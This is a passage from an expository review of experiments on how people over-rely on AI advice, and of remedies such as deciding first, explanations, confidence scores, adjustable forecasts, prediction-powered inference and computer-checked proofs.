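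Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that holding professional pilots accountable had no significant effect, perhaps because pilots already expect to answer for their mistakes. Scientists may be similar, since their names are on their papers. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Pennock (2026) argues that scientists should oversee the agents, disclose their use and answer questions about the results. The argument is ethical and provides no evidence that such a duty would make scientists check more.

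Accountability also helps only if people have something to check the AI against, as Skitka's students did with their accurate gauges. A chemist who is accountable for a prediction but cannot test it may reject more predictions, both right and wrong. In experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, paying people for accuracy only slightly increased "I don't know" answers among those with AI.

Skitka tested instructions and training in a flight simulation with 144 students. Some were told that they could verify the aid's directives, and others were told that they had to. A third group also learned what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" with every directive.

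Neither the order to verify nor the on-screen prompt made a significant difference. Students who had learned about the errors still obeyed an average of 2.59 of the six false directives (43%), compared with 3.84 among those who had only learned that they could verify. The training had no significant effect on omission errors, so students may have learned to check the aid's directives but not to look for what it left out. A scientist with similar training might check the papers an LLM cites without searching for the ones it missed.

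Whether training helps people who use LLMs is less clear. The trial by Qazi and colleagues cannot settle this, because all its physicians had taken the same course. To measure its benefit, researchers would have to assign the course at random and give everyone both right and wrong LLM answers.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three ways to make people think before they follow an AI. In one, participants made a decision, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. For comparison, some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and others worked without AI.

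The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. The simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient. It combines the three methods, whose results did not differ significantly. The last row is derived from the two rows above it.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Thinking first |
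|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Thinking first raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and seems to have lowered it by about 5 points when the AI was right. The methods therefore did more than make people distrust all of the AI's answers. But the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the gain and the loss almost cancelled out. If both effects stayed the same, thinking first would reduce overall accuracy with an AI that was wrong less than about a fifth of the time.

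The methods had other drawbacks. Participants rated the system as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64 when they saw the suggestion immediately). People who enjoy thinking hard benefited most. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, only this group improved significantly when the AI was wrong.

### Explanations and displayed confidence

An explanation can help people notice a bad answer or make that answer more persuasive. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), online participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test, with about 100 people in each condition. Everyone who worked with the AI saw its recommendation and confidence level, and some also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words that supported the recommendation.

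Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews, people averaged 89% accuracy with the AI's confidence score alone and 88% when an explanation was added. Explaining the AI's choice tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right, but on beer reviews and law questions it lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong. On those two tasks, it made people more likely to agree with the AI but no better at judging whether it was right. In another condition, the explanation also gave evidence for the second-best answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases but were not significantly more accurate, perhaps because doubting its answer did not help them find the right one.

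Showing people the AI's confidence scores looked more promising. On beer reviews, people who saw the scores were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the AI and 82% for people working alone. Following the AI at random could not have produced a result better than both. Seven of the AI's eight errors were in the less confident half of its 50 recommendations, so someone with time to check only 25 reviews would have known which ones to check.

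However, no group saw the recommendations without confidence scores, and participants learned after each review whether they had been right, so the feedback may explain part of the result. The researchers also had to recalibrate the scores because the model's original scores did not reliably indicate its accuracy. In *To Trust or to Think*, a message that appeared when the AI was uncertain made no significant difference.

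A trial with doctors seems more favourable to explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. The ranges in the table reflect whether GPT-4's explanation was correct.

| Output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed | Doctors' gain over no AI |
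|---|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | 5.0 points |
| A ranked list of five diagnoses | 65% for the first | 75–88% | 63–80% | 2.5 points |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | 12.2 points |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps doctors spot errors, but the figures support this only in comparison with the ranked list. Doctors who saw the reasoning followed about as many wrong diagnoses as doctors who saw the plain output, and slightly more correct diagnoses.

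GPT-4 also did better when it reasoned step by step, so the doctors who saw its reasoning received better advice. Their advantage remained after statistical adjustment for this difference. But the reasoning had no significant effect in cases where every kind of output was right or every kind was wrong.

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors who see a ranked list of five named options are less likely to think of others. A scientist who chooses from an LLM's list of hypotheses could also fail to consider hypotheses that aren't on it.

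Results on explanations may differ because people benefit from explanations only when checking an answer is much easier than solving the problem, as in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues. An explanation that only gives reasons for an answer may be no easier to check than the answer itself.

Even good explanations don't help people who ignore them. Marai and colleagues argue that researchers who study explanations wrongly assume users are motivated. The group wants visual displays that encourage scepticism in people who would not explore a model themselves, but has not tested them in a trial.

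### Letting people adjust a forecast

People are more willing to use a model if they can slightly change its forecasts. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to forecast high school students' percentiles on a maths test. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a model that they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

In the first experiment, with 288 people in a laboratory, 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, and 76% chose it when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. In the second, with 816 online participants, 47% chose the model when they could not adjust its forecasts, and 71% chose it when they could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles. Nearly as many (68%) chose it when the limit was 2 percentiles.

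Participants who could adjust the forecasts were more accurate because more of them used the model, not because their adjustments improved it. In a third experiment, people chose a method for a second round of forecasts:

| Method chosen | Average error in percentiles |
|---|---|
| The model with adjustments of up to 10 percentiles | 17.9 |
| The model alone | 18.2 |
| The model with unlimited adjustments | 20.3 |
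| Their own forecasts | 24.5 |

The difference between the first two rows could be due to chance. People picked their own methods, so those who chose the model may have differed from those who did not. But the researchers randomly offered people either limited or unlimited adjustments, and the groups offered limited adjustments did better.

Letting people adjust a model's forecasts therefore makes them follow the model more, but does not help them find its errors. This is useful if the model forecasts better than they do, as it did here. If the model were worse, being able to adjust its forecasts could lead people to adopt bad ones, and small adjustments would leave most of the error in place. The remedy is not specific to algorithms, since people in a supplementary study were also more willing to use another participant's forecasts if they could adjust them.

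A laboratory could offer chemists similar freedom without losing many discoveries. In the screening example, a chemist who replaced 10 of the 200 flagged compounds with their own choices would lose at most about 1.4 discoveries on average. No one has tested whether this would make chemists more willing to use the model.

### Practice with feedback

Practice made people less willing to use a model in the 2015 experiments. In the third adjustment experiment, however, participants learned their average error after ten forecasts, and over 80% of each group then chose to use the model in some way. Of those who had been able to adjust its forecasts, 30% now chose the model alone, compared with 12% of those who had not. Participants may have been more tolerant than those in 2015 because everyone could now choose a method that allowed adjustments, or because they had seen an average error instead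 of each miss. Every group received feedback, so the experiment cannot show whether feedback helped.

Feedback may be more useful when people can judge each answer separately. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people who received feedback and rewards followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers and slightly more of its right ones, which is what a good remedy should achieve. Scientists seldom get feedback so quickly, because an experiment can take months and many predictions are never tested in one.

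### Recording predictions and testing rejected candidates

Scientists can make better use of the feedback they get by writing down their own prediction before they see the model's. Suppose a chemist and a model disagree about 40 compounds, and laboratory tests of all 40 show that the model was right about 28. That is 70% of the disagreements, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the chemist has good reason to follow the model when no other evidence favors either prediction. The chemist might also find in the notes a type of compound on which their own predictions are usually right.

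The proposal to record a prediction first is based on reasoning, and the closest experimental evidence is mixed. Deciding first reduced over-reliance in the meal task, but seeing a model's forecast first can help if the model is more accurate than the person. In Dietvorst's first adjustment experiment, people's forecasts differed from the model's by about 8 percentiles on average when they saw the model's forecast first, and by about 19 when they didn't see it. The group that always saw the model's forecasts made smaller errors than the group that had to either accept them unchanged or do without them. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which early suggestions improved doctors' diagnoses and late ones made little difference. Recording a prediction first therefore makes most sense when the scientist has information the model lacks, or as an occasional check on whether the scientist or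 the model is more accurate.

The record covers only the compounds the laboratory tests. To estimate what a model misses, the laboratory also has to test some of the compounds the model rejected. In the screening example, even testing 200 rejected compounds chosen at random would give little reassurance.

A laboratory that can spare only a few tests could use them on the rejected compounds the model is most likely to have misjudged, such as those from chemical families missing from its training data. The study by Jia and colleagues suggests that less selective data can improve a model, but it did not test whether chemists then relied on the model more sensibly. For AI-written analyses, null-model audits and access to logs similarly give scientists evidence that is missing from the finished result.

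### Correcting estimates with a measured sample

A scientist who needs only an average does not have to decide which predictions to trust. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine many predictions with a smaller number of measurements:

estimate = average prediction for the unmeasured cases + average of (measurement − prediction) for the measured cases

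The second term measures the predictions' average error and corrects for it. In the earlier example of social media posts, 60% of the first group supported a policy, but the classifier labelled only 52% as supportive. Suppose the researcher has 10,000 unread posts from this group and reads another 400, chosen at random. The classifier misses 48 of the 240 supportive posts in this sample and wrongly labels 16 of the other 160 as supportive. Its count is too low by 32 posts out of 400, or 8 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 52% + 8% = 60%.

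The margin of error, for 95% confidence, is:

margin = 1.96 × √(variance of the errors ÷ *n* + variance of the predictions ÷ *N*)

Here *n* is the number of measured cases and *N* the number of unmeasured ones. Because *N* is large, the margin depends mainly on how much the classifier's errors vary. In the table's second group, true support is 40%, but the classifier mistakes so much sarcasm for support that it labels 50% as supportive. The estimates are what the researcher would get on average.

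| Method | First group (truth 60%) | Second group (truth 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the classifier's labels as measurements | 52% ± 1.0 | 50% ± 1.0 |
| Use only the 400 posts read by hand | 60% ± 4.8 | 40% ± 4.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 60% ± 4.0 | 40% ± 5.0 |
| PPI++, a later version | 60% ± 3.6 | 40% ± 4.2 |

The difference between the groups almost disappears in the classifier's labels, but prediction-powered inference recovers it if the researcher reads a sample from each group. Applying the first group's correction to the second would raise the second group's estimate to 58%, even further from the true value.

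In the first group, reading 400 posts and using the classifier gives the same precision as reading about 590 without it. In the second group, the classifier is so poor that the original method does slightly worse than ignoring the classifier. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by choosing how much weight to give the predictions. A weight of 0 ignores them and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The best weight in the second group is about 0.46.

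Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their method on real datasets with known answers. In one test, they asked whether certain chemical modifications of proteins are more common in regions without a fixed structure. They needed 799 measured examples to establish the link without predictions, but only 316 when they also used predictions from AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Across six such comparisons, the method reduced the number of measurements needed by 15% to 60%. In every application, treating predictions as measurements gave a range that missed the true value.

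The basic method assumes that the measured cases are a random sample of the population being studied and that the model was not trained on them. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes a version for researchers who must train the model on their own measurements. Neither version can correct errors in the measurements. Both versions correct averages, not individual predictions, so a chemist cannot use them to determine which compound will bind.

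The method's guarantee is mathematical and holds however much the researcher trusts the model. But it protects only researchers who measure a sample and apply the correction, and these tests did not examine whether researchers would do so.

### Computer-checked proofs and explanations on video

When an AI gives a proof as complete Lean code, mathematicians do not need to judge it line by line. They still have to check that the formal statement and its definitions express the intended theorem, but these are usually much shorter than the proof.

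A computer can check a proof, but it can't check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the numbers are treated as natural numbers, so a formula may not mean what it would in a textbook. A statement's assumptions may also contradict each other, such as by requiring a number to be both above 5 and below 3. Any conclusion follows from contradictory assumptions, so the computer will accept a valid proof of a theorem that applies to nothing. To catch these mistakes, mathematicians can test the formal statement on simple cases or ask a colleague to formalise the theorem independently.

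An author may not understand their own proof, even if it is correct. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, writes that AI increasingly produces work of major-conference quality in theoretical computer science with almost no human help, and calls for conferences and journals to reconsider their roles. In 2026, STOC, a leading conference in the field, offered authors an optional AI review of their mathematical rigour and did not share the review with the committee that selects papers.

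The theoretical computer science conference STOC adopted experimental rules for 2027, explained in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026). The programme committee's reason is that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission needs a video in which an author explains the work. Each author can submit at most five papers, and submissions are public and carry the authors' names. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

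A video tests whether an author understands a proof, but not whether the proof is correct. An author could fluently explain a false proof or recite an explanation written by an AI. Still, preparing the video may help authors notice what they do not understand. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people rated their understanding of everyday devices lower after trying to explain how the devices work. That experiment did not involve mathematicians or AI, so the case for the videos still rests mostly on reasoning.

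The rules have not kept the number of submissions down. STOC's public list showed 1,665 in November 2026, compared with about 800 for each of the two previous conferences. If each video lasted ten minutes, watching them all would take about 280 hours.
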